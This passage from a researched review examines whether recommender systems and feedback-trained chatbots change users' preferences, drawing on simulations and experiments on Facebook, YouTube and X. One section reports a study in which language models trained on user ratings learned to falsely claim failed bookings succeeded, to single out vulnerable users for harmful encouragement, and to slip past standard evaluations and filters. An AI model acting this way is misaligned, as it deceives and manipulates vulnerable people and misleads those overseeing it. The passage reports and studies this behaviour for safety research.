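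Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a simple baseline policy earned rewards similar to the trained policy's. It recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with the source that had the highest click rate. They see this as a further reason for concern, since training repeatedly produced policies that tamper with preferences when other policies did about as well. But the baseline also polarises people. About three of its ten random recommendations to a left-wing user would be right-wing articles, and each of these makes her more partisan. A policy that never showed people articles from the opposing side would give a clearer measure of how much reward comes from polarisation.

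They used a plain table of values, although large recommenders need neural networks, because table-based Q-learning provably converges on the best policy. A neural network might miss a high-reward tampering strategy and settle on a safe one. The proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The six counts do not quite meet this condition, because they leave out the order of events. A click on a left-wing article is stronger evidence of a user's original politics if it comes before any right-wing articles than if it comes after several. The recommender still learned the tampering strategy each time they retrained it, despite the missing information.

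### Rewarding manipulation on purpose

Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded every click equally, and polarisation emerged as a way to get more clicks. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) examines what happens when the designer wants to change people's opinions. Each simulated user has a political belief between −1 and 1, which moves towards articles close to it and away from distant ones. Users who keep getting articles they don't click may leave for good.

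Sparr trained three deep Q-networks. One earned reward for any click, one only for clicks on far-left or far-right articles, and one only for clicks on moderate articles. The thesis compares them with two simpler recommenders on the same 1,000 test users:

| Recommender | Recommendations clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule: sample, then repeat what gets clicks | 61% | 20% |
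| Network rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Network rewarded for extreme clicks only | 59% | 18% |
| Network rewarded for moderate clicks only | 51% | 23% |

The network rewarded for extreme clicks moved most users to the two ends of the scale. It began with articles near a user's own belief and introduced more extreme ones later. This order worked because articles in the simulation have more influence on users who have already clicked a lot. The network also showed far-left articles to some moderately right-wing users, which pushed them further right. It did worst with centrists, nearly half of whom left the platform. It still got almost as many clicks overall as the network with the ordinary reward, so a platform operator who tracked only engagement might not notice the manipulation.

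The network with the ordinary reward caused little change in belief on average, although it gathered users into clusters on the left and right. This need not conflict with Kasirzadeh and Evans's result. Both learners planned ahead, but polarisation increased clicks much more in their simulation than in Sparr's. In Sparr's, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the article and the user's belief, and there are articles for every belief. A moderate who gets moderate articles therefore clicks about as often as an extremist who gets extreme ones, so turning one into the other gains few clicks. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarisation could nearly double a strong partisan's click rate.

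### Language models that learn whom to manipulate

Chatbots also respond to people over a series of turns, and developers can train them on users' ratings much as platforms train recommenders on clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what such training teaches a language model. In each round, other language models played users who talked with the model and rated its replies. Training then made the replies in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and those in the worst-rated sixteenth less likely.

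The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When asked to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, the model learned to tell users the booking had succeeded. It also learned to encourage people who wanted approval for drinking, gambling or theft. Models from the Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

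In one set of conversations modelled on therapy, only 2% of users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and their profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to give the other 98% appropriate advice. Even in a variation where the two groups could be told apart only by their favourite colour, the model learned to target the users who liked red.

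In another variation, the model received the same opening information about both groups, so it could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Much like a recommender using a user state, the model inferred from a short history what kind of person it was dealing with and treated people differently as a result.

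Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, and they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those in preferences or values. Most of their cases fit that distinction. For example, a model that lies about a booking exploits what the user can't see without changing what she wants.

One scenario comes closer to user tampering. The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling, and the model's advice affects her decision. If she tries it, the simulation gives her a good experience, and she rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks and push users towards the harmful choice. It gains later reward by influencing the user first, but it influences only a single decision, and the researchers describe the set-up as unrealistic.

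These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour. Training was unstable at that length, and they concluded that their method did not optimise well enough over many steps. If so, the longer conversations may have contained incentives that the model did not learn to act on. The scenarios may also have offered little extra reward for long-term manipulation.

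The targeting makes this behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference after training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores matched the original model's. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Averages over all users could also miss a recommender that learned to change the tastes of a similarly small group.

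No real people took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. They also cite a user study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach language models to convince evaluators that wrong answers are right. That study supports the claim that models learn to game real human judgement, but it does not test whether they learn to change what people want.

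### Invented users and the missing recurrent test

Everyone who tested recommenders this way decided in advance how their users would change. Krueger and colleagues call their news site "extremely crude" and point out that it is designed to make users shift. Kasirzadeh and Evans answer that they wanted to make tampering possible and see whether a learner would find it, not to reproduce polarisation in detail. This is a fair defence of what they showed, because they wrote the polarisation rule but did not program the recommender to show left-wing users a run of right-wing articles and then switch back.

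The defence doesn't show how often real platforms offer the same opportunity. The polarisation rule draws on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people's opinions more extreme. But Sparr also cites a field experiment in which exposure to opposing news outlets reduced hostility towards the other side. Both findings can be true, since opinions and hostility differ, but neither shows how many more political articles a person will click after seeing one she dislikes. How much the system gains from the strategy depends on that number.

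Simulated learners also find such strategies more easily, because they can try out recommendations on as many artificial users as they need and observe what follows. To learn the polarising strategy from other policies' logs, a recommender like YouTube's would need enough examples in which several unpopular articles in a row were followed by popular ones. Earlier recommenders that favoured whatever people clicked would seldom have produced such sequences.

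Scale probably makes discovery harder still. The prisoner's dilemma has two moves, and the political recommender chooses among three sources, while YouTube's chose among millions of videos. But scale may not be a reliable barrier. In the language-model study, a model with eight billion parameters found a strategy for 2% of its users after a few rounds of training. However, that model had already learned a great deal about people from text, whereas a recommender that starts with only item identifiers and clicks has not.

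The main demonstrations also do not test recurrent memory. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma receives no input, and the news recommender receives only the current user's type. Kasirzadeh and Evans used six counts as input. Sparr's networks read a fixed list of the last 100 recommendations and clicks, and Sparr leaves recurrent layers to future work. Williams and colleagues used transformers. The six counts were enough for tampering, so a recurrent network is not necessary, but these studies do not show whether one makes tampering more likely.

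Carroll and colleagues used recurrent policies in their 2022 simulation, with an LSTM of 64 cells. The version with a discount factor of 0.99 moved users far from their initial preferences, and the myopic version moved them in a similar way but much less. Because both versions had the same memory, the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon. It is weak evidence about the effect of recurrence, since every policy was recurrent and also received ready-made estimates of the user's preferences. Those estimates supplied much of the information that a user state would otherwise have to hold.

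Researchers could use the simulator described in *RecSim NG* (2021) to test directly whether recurrence makes tampering easier. It lets them vary how much history a policy receives, how many steps of reward it counts and how quickly users' interests change, and its training method works with recurrent policies. An experiment could train recommenders with no memory, a short list of recent events or a recurrent state, each with a short and a long horizon, then repeat all the training with users whose interests never change. If recurrence makes tampering easier, the recurrent long-horizon recommender should give up more early clicks than the others when interests can change, and this difference should disappear when they can't.

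## Can a recommender that does not plan ahead change its users?

The tampering strategies described so far give up early clicks to get more later, but a recommender can also change its users without giving up any clicks. A myopic recommender shows Nadia cooking videos because it predicts that she will click them. If watching them makes her fonder of cooking, she clicks more of them, her user state changes, and the next slate contains more cooking. Her clicks also enter the logged data, so the next round of training raises the predicted appeal of cooking for her and for people with similar histories. This happens even though training never rewards the recommender for changing her taste. How much this loop can change someone's tastes depends on how they respond to exposure.

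### Moving towards what one already likes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a user who moves towards content she likes and away from content she dislikes. A vector p stands for her preferences and a vector q for each item, and both always have length 1. Their product is her affinity for the item, which is positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. Each item she watches changes her preferences in two steps:

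$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1}\rVert}$$

The first step adds the item to her preferences in proportion to her affinity for it. The second scales the result back to length 1. The number η sets how impressionable she is.

Suppose Nadia's preferences are 0.6 for chess and 0.8 for cooking, and η is 0.5. Her affinity for a pure chess video is 0.6, so watching one adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to her chess preference, giving (0.9, 0.8). Dividing by this vector's length, 1.20, gives (0.75, 0.66). The table shows the results of watching more chess videos and, for comparison, a run of cooking videos.

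| Videos watched | Chess and cooking preferences, chess videos only | Chess and cooking preferences, cooking videos only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.66 | 0.45, 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.86, 0.51 | 0.32, 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.93, 0.37 | 0.22, 0.98 |

A user who started at −0.6 for chess would fall to −0.93 after three chess videos. In the last column, Nadia loses most of her interest in chess without seeing any chess videos. This happens because the vector has a fixed length, so one interest can grow only if others shrink. A real person might come to like cooking more without liking chess less.

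A myopic recommender with these two videos would choose cooking, because 0.8 is more than 0.6, and would keep choosing it. Nadia's affinity for what she sees then climbs towards 1, the maximum. Over an endless series of videos, the total shortfall from that maximum is only 0.40, which is the most a recommender could gain by planning ahead, however long its horizon. Repeating chess would have worked almost as well, with a total shortfall of 0.92. Dean and Morgenstern prove more generally that repeating any item the user likes at all keeps the total shortfall below a fixed limit. A recommender can do well in this model with very little information about its users, because their preferences move to match what it shows.

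Earlier work with the same rule found that when everyone sees the same content, a population splits into two opposed camps. Personalised recommendations instead draw each person towards their own nearest item. If there are fewer items than people, differences between people with similar preferences disappear, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

### Keeping a taste where it is

They then change the goal and reward the recommender for keeping the user's preferences close to where they started. Repeating the item closest to her taste does not achieve this, since she drifts towards it unless it matches her exactly. Their solution is to choose items at random from a carefully weighted mix. If item i has probability α, the average effect of one recommendation, before rescaling, is

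$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde p_{t+1}] = (I + \eta\,\Sigma)\,p_t, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_i \alpha_i\, q_i q_i^\top$$

The eigenvectors of Σ are the directions it stretches without turning. If Nadia's preferences lie along one of them, the average step only lengthens her vector, and the rescaling cancels the extra length.

With only pure chess and pure cooking videos, an equal mix keeps Nadia's preferences where they are on average, but it is not stable. If chance produced three cooking videos in a row, her chess preference would fall to 0.22, and the same mix would then, on average, keep it there. A stable mix has to reinforce her original taste more strongly than any other direction, so that it pulls her back after a chance run of similar videos. If the catalogue also has an item at (0.8, 0.6), which leans towards chess, and one at (0.352, 0.936), which leans towards cooking, an equal mix of those two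 is stable. Nadia's affinity for each is 0.96. Watching the first moves her chess preference from 0.60 to 0.67, and then watching the second brings it back to 0.58.

The method requires a catalogue with suitable items on every side of the user's taste. She must also become less impressionable over time, with η shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t. If η stays constant, her preferences never settle, although they can stay close to the target when η is small. The method also requires her initial preferences as an input. Dean and Morgenstern show that these can in principle be inferred from ratings if the items shown cover every dimension of taste, but they leave a method for noisy ratings to future work. However, collecting the ratings also changes her preferences.

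Once Nadia's taste has settled, her affinity for each item in the mix is 0.96. Repeating either item would soon raise her affinity for it to almost 1, so the platform gives up about 4% of her affinity at every step for as long as it leaves her taste alone. It would avoid this loss only if the catalogue contained an item that matched her taste exactly.

### Runaway interests and fading memories

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models interests with no upper limit. Each time a simulated user sees an item, her interest in it rises by a small amount δ if she clicks and falls by δ if she does not. The value of δ varies by item and is negative for some, so clicking on those items makes her tire of them. The more interested she is, the more likely she is to click. An interest is degenerate if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from its starting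 point.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a user's liking or dislike grows without limit if, once it is strong, each exposure tends to strengthen it by at least some minimum amount. Under this condition, even random recommendations push users to extremes, and the recommender only affects how fast this happens. The result does not cover users who get bored. In the simplest version of the model, an interest that tends to return to a middle level stays bounded.

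Jiang and colleagues simulated 5,000 steps with 100 items, showing the user five at a time. Random recommendations changed the user's interests most slowly. Two standard bandit learners changed them faster, and a myopic recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests was faster still. A recommender that always showed the five items with the largest δ was the fastest by far, and they describe it as maximising long-term engagement.

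That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that a long horizon adds a great deal. The fastest recommender ignored the user's current interests, and some of them fell to the negative extreme. In this model, her interest in an item can change only when it is displayed, so the recommender must have kept showing her things she disliked more and more. A recommender planning for clicks would have dropped them. The measure of speed also exaggerates the effect on behaviour. An interest of 5 gives a 99.3% chance of a click, so growth from 5 to 50 barely changes what she does.

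Adding a little randomness to the myopic recommender sped up the change in users, because the recommender found items by chance whose appeal grew faster, but larger amounts of randomness slowed the change. A steady supply of new items stopped the runaway growth for the random recommender and both bandit learners, but not for the two recommenders with perfect knowledge.

*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023) models a user whose liking for each item depends on the mix of items she has chosen before, with older choices counting less. This discounting is part of the user's preferences, so it is separate from recency bias in a recurrent recommender. She sees a menu of several items and picks one with a probability proportional to her liking for it. Her tastes can recover, because the influence of old choices fades once she starts making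 different ones. They can also reverse, whereas in Dean and Morgenstern's model, showing someone an item can never turn her dislike of it into liking.

Agarwal and Brown prove that if a user's liking for an item roughly follows her familiarity with it, a recommender that plans ahead can bring her choices close to almost any mix of items, even though it starts without knowing exactly how her memory affects her liking. One of their methods keeps the target item on every menu and fills the other places with the items she has chosen least.

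A small example shows what planning gains. Nadia has watched only cooking, and each past choice counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. Her liking for a topic is 0.02 plus 0.98 times its share of her memory. Each menu offers two topics, and the platform earns 0.6 when she picks cooking, 1 when she picks chess and nothing otherwise. A myopic recommender offers cooking and chess, which earns 0.61 on average, and Nadia picks chess once in 51 times. A planner offers chess and another topic she has never watched, which earns only 0.50 on average, but she picks chess half the time. After she picks it once, she has an 86% chance of picking it from the next such menu.

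The myopic recommender also makes the switch to chess, but later. Once Nadia happens to pick chess, pairing it with an unfamiliar alternative becomes the better menu even for immediate reward. Planning brings the switch forward from about the 51st menu to about the second.

If familiarity does not increase liking, steering users can be much harder. Agarwal and Brown prove that for some patterns of preference, even approximating the best achievable mix is computationally intractable. For some users with short memories, no method does well within a reasonable time. A planning recommender's power in this model therefore depends largely on the assumption that familiarity increases liking, which the paper takes from earlier research and does not test.

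### Retraining on the recommender's own results

Platforms also retrain their recommenders on data that earlier recommendations helped to produce. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a toy example in which a film recommender trained this way wrongly predicts that two users have the same preferences and starts recommending them the same films. This error would not occur if the recommender chose films at random.

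*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated 24 months of the feedback loop, starting from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. For each simulated purchase, the user either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently, and the recommender retrained as new purchases came in. The researchers varied the adoption rate, the share of purchases that came from the list. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with a smaller Amazon sample and with listening records from the music service Last.fm.

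Both papers measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of them. The table compares full adoption with no adoption at the end of the 24 months, for the algorithms with the most distinctive results.

| Algorithm and data | Each person's own consumption | Consumption across everyone | Overlap between people |
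|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, Amazon, 2025 | Gini 11% lower | Diversity 28% lower | Up 110% |
| NeuMF, Amazon, 2025 | Gini 35% lower | About the same | Down by up to 33% |
| SpectralCF, Amazon, 2026 | Among the smallest gains in diversity | Gini up from 0.71 to 0.95 | More than doubled |
| ItemKNN, Last.fm, 2026 | Largest gain in diversity | More diverse than under the other algorithms | Slightly down |

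Recommendations tended to make each person's consumption more even, while several algorithms concentrated the population's purchases on fewer items. LightGCN, which spreads information through a network of who bought what, recommended only the 20 most popular items. NeuMF, a neural network that was the most accurate predictor in the 2025 comparison, kept people different from one another. On Last.fm, where tastes overlap less to begin with, no algorithm raised the overlap between people by more than about 15%.

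In their 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues also report that individual diversity fell month by month at every adoption rate. They conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes, and that the apparent gain in diversity comes from comparing adoption rates at a single moment. But consumption also narrowed at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows recommendations, so the recommender cannot be the cause in that case. The more likely cause is the rule for users' own choices, which draws 40% of the options from items the person has bought most and another 40% from items popular with everyone.

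A low Gini coefficient also does not mean people are exploring. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, listeners mostly spread their attention more evenly over artists they already played.

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who had no preferences. In each of 50 rounds, every user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and gave it a good rating, and the algorithms retrained on the result. They tested eight personalised algorithms on four datasets of films, music and product reviews. Recommendations became more concentrated in almost every case, which users' tastes could not have caused. The main exception was NeuMF on the smallest film dataset, where diversity increased. Two simple linear models, EASE and SLIM, were among the more accurate, but they recommended a shrinking part of the catalogue.

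Consumption can shift even without retraining. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) tested a large production recommender built on a recurrent network. They froze its weights, so only the user state changed from step to step. Each simulated user started with one random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity, and then picked at random from slates of ten. The first pick was on average 33 percentile points more popular, and after 50 steps, picks averaged the 83rd percentile. The starting item's popularity made almost no difference. Even simulated users who avoided popular items gradually consumed more popular ones after the first step.

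### Habits without a change of taste

A person can also come to use a platform more than is good for them while their underlying tastes stay the same. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model this as a game between a user and a recommender, each with their own rewards. The user learns in two ways. Habit assigns a value to each action from the rewards that followed it in the past, while planning works out where the action is likely to lead. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

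$$Q = \beta\, Q_{\text{planning}} + (1-\beta)\, Q_{\text{habit}}$$

Suppose opening the app has a habit value of 5 and a planning value of 1, while going for a walk has a habit value of 2 and a planning value of 3. With β at 0.3, the app scores higher, 3.8 to 2.3. With β at 0.8, the walk scores higher, 2.8 to 1.8.

In the simulation, a short session on the app can turn into a long one, and long sessions have unpleasant after-effects. The recommender is a simple bandit that gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user refuses. It keeps a running average for each kind of content and does not plan. Even so, when most content was highly addictive to the simulated users, they mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards over their long-run interests. When most content was not addictive to them, users gradually left the platform.

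Livella and colleagues then added a second module that gains points when the user stays away and loses them when use is prolonged. This reduced addictive behaviour, but many users stopped using the platform entirely. Letting both modules learn from every interaction produced more balanced use. The short paper gives no percentages for these outcomes, and its users are artificial. It does show that compulsive use can develop through changes in the user's habits, even when the recommender does not plan beyond the next response and the rewards from content never change.

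People may also notice such effects and resist them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who use a platform less to limit how far their opinions drift, even though they miss content as a result. Most earlier models assume that users consume whatever the platform recommends and that this content always influences them.

### What a long horizon adds

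Only some of these models allow preferences to change, so narrower consumption means different things in each.

| Model | What can change in the user | Does the recommender look ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Morgenstern | Preferences | Not when it simply maximises affinity |
| Jiang and colleagues | Interest in each item | Only the fastest one, and imperfectly |
| Agarwal and Brown | Liking, through memory of past choices | Yes |
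| Barlacchi and colleagues, in both papers | Purchase history, which shapes later choices; no separate taste | No |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | Nothing | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Nothing | No |
| Livella and colleagues | Habits, while the rewards from content stay fixed | No |

Users' viewing can narrow even if they choose at random, so narrowing alone is not evidence of a change in taste, let alone of user tampering. A same-slate test would distinguish random choice from a change in taste, because random choosers would pick from a fixed slate the same way they did before.

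When tastes can change, a myopic recommender mostly strengthens the ones people already have. Planning can add little to this, as the limit of 0.40 in Nadia's case shows. Planning matters more when the profitable change begins with a loss. The invented user described earlier clicked less at first when shown topic B, so she would never have come to like B under a myopic recommender that knew her click rates. Such a recommender would not have shown the simulated partisans a run of articles they disliked. Where chance exposure can start the change, as in the menu example, planning mainly makes it happen sooner. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a simulation of a nutrition coach by Vandeputte and colleagues, in which strategies that looked ahead were better at changing what people ate.

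If η were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the shift towards chess that took Nadia three videos would take 122, or about twelve hours of viewing at six minutes each. A planner with a horizon of four to ten hours would have much less reason to cultivate a taste that grew so slowly. The myopic loop would still continue, because it doesn't depend on the change producing a benefit within any particular time.

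## What do experiments on real people show?

Experiments on people can measure how quickly recommendations change them, a rate that the designers of the simulations had to assume. Researchers randomly assign participants to different recommendations or feeds and then compare the groups, so any difference too large to be explained by chance comes from the assignment. But most of these experiments measured political opinions, and few measured tastes like Nadia's for chess. Even fewer measured participants again after the treatment ended.

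### Ratings and the number on the screen

Many services show users a prediction of how much they will like an item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether this prediction affects the rating the user then gives. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most saw a "system rating" of 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers had assigned at random. Among people who saw the number before the episode, those shown 4.5 gave an average rating of 3.48 and those shown 1.5 gave 2.78, while people who saw no number gave 3.22. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average.

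The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants. The researchers raised its prediction by 1.5 points for some people and lowered it by 1.5 for others. Ratings in the two groups differed by 0.52 points, or 0.53 standard deviations, after allowing for the original predictions. Showing an unaltered prediction made no difference compared with showing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes while seeing predictions that the researchers had shifted by various amounts, and each point of shift moved the rating by about 0.35 points.

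The 2013 journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, provides weak evidence that they do, if a preference is something that lasts beyond the rating screen. In the first experiment, the effect was about as large when participants saw the predicted rating after the episode, too late to change how much they had enjoyed watching it. This points to anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. But when the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap shrank from 0.70 points to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, so people also seem to have given the number more weight when they trusted its source. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), by the same team, found that the size of the bias also depends on how the screen displays the prediction. Participants rated each item once,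 right away, with no later follow-up to test whether their preferences had changed.

Anchoring still matters to a recommender that learns from ratings. Displaying a prediction moves the user's rating closer to it, which makes the recommender look more accurate and biases the data for its next round of training. This is an auto-induced distributional shift that can happen without any change in users' tastes. Anchoring also affects the earlier test for telling a discovered taste from a changed one. That test relies on ratings collected straight after viewing, so Nadia would have to give them without seeing a prediction.

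### Three changes to Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and researchers at Meta altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months and surveyed them about politics. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) moved posts down the feed if they came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's political leaning. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. A third experiment removed reshared posts, according to a summary by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

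| Experiment | What people saw | What people did | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, 23,377 Facebook users | 36% of content from like-minded sources, against 54% in the control group | Engaged less with like-minded posts in total, but more often per post seen | No measurable effect on eight measures |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram users | A substantially different mix of political content | Spent substantially less time on the platforms | No detectable effect |
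| Reshares removed, about 23,000 Facebook users | Less than half the usual share of political news | Clicked and reacted less | No detectable effect |

Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, in either direction, on all eight of their measures. One of these was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. In all three experiments, the estimated effect on affective polarization was below 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 on either side. In the experiment on reshares, however, participants who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news, according to Scimex, a science news service.

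The like-minded posts that stayed visible were probably not typical, so the rise in engagement per post may not show that people stayed just as interested in such posts after three months of seeing fewer of them. If demotion removed the weaker posts and left those from close friends, that alone would raise the rate.

### Half an hour of slanted recommendations

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of four recommendations. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube and rearranged them. A balanced list had two liberal and two conservative videos. A slanted list had three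 videos on the same side as the last one watched and one on the other. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and immediately after it.

When people chose from slanted lists instead of balanced ones, the share of liberal videos they picked was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. People picking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, so the change in the lists accounts for the whole shift. The effect on viewing time was inconsistent. In one experiment, slanted lists increased it by 7.3 minutes among moderates who had started with a liberal video, and in another they reduced it by 4.9 minutes among moderates who had started with a conservative one.

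Opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 to 0.04. Nearly all the differences in opinion between people shown slanted lists and people shown balanced ones were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the 95% confidence interval reached 0.04, equivalent to 16% of them moving one step on every five-point question.

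The method could detect persuasion, since moderates who began with a conservative video and then saw slanted lists ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. Liu and colleagues also tested the idea of a rabbit hole by showing 1,032 people a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme with each video or stayed at one level. The escalation had no detectable effect on opinions.

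One comparison in the data is close to a same-slate test. Under the balanced system, every moderate chose from two liberal and two conservative videos, whichever side the opening video had taken. The opening video had no detectable effect on which side they chose next. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, by contrast, a single article from the other side immediately made partisans more likely to click on articles from their own. This suggests that the effect their recommender exploited is not easy to produce in an ordinary viewer, though it doesn't refute the simulation, because the simulated partisans held strong views and saw several such articles.

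The site did not use anyone's watch history to personalise recommendations, so it had no user state. Liu and colleagues mention a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. In that experiment, nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but, again, had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found larger political effects. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers asked Twitter users how each post made them feel about their own political side and the other one. Posts selected by the engagement-based algorithm made people feel worse about the other side than posts from a chronological feed did. People reported these feelings just after reading the posts, and the paper does not establish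 whether the feelings last.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder real feeds without the platform's help, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, 1,256 US users took part in the summer of 2024. Their hostility towards the other party fell when they saw fewer such posts and rose when they saw more, by about as much as it changes nationally in three years. This does not contradict the Facebook results, because Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, most of it unrelated to politics, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts.

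In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active US users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper's main text reports them.

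| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.035, not significant |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01, not significant |
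| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

People who switched the algorithm on moved to the right on current issues but did not change their party or feel more hostile to the other one. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and far fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. Gauthier and colleagues found that Republicans and independents accounted for the change in views, while Democrats hardly moved.

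The accounts people followed also changed. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on were following conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed (a difference of 3.7 percentage points, 95% interval 0.5 to 7.0). People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching it off had no effect, because accounts people had found through the algorithm continued to supply similar posts. If so, earlier experiments that removed an algorithm from people who had used it for years could have missed much of its influence.

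Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and such people may respond differently to what they see. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

### Giving everyone the same policy afterwards

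Nobody in the X experiment answered a survey weeks after the treatment ended, so the claim that opinions persisted rests on the asymmetry and on the accounts people followed. Nyhan and colleagues measured attitudes while they were still demoting posts, and Liu and colleagues measured them as soon as the videos finished. A measurement taken during the treatment mixes the current feed's effect on people with the lasting effects of the earlier feed.

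Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google separated them. Their subject was how people learn to notice or ignore the advertisements beside search results. The experiment has three periods:

1. Both groups get the ordinary system, A, which checks that they behave alike to begin with.
2. One group stays on A while the other gets a changed system, B, typically for about three months.
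3. Both groups get A again.

In the last period everyone gets the same system, so any difference in behaviour must come from what people experienced before. Comparing the groups during the second period would work much less well, because the immediate effect of B is usually much larger than the learned effect and varies with the season and with other changes to the service. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for this variation by modelling.

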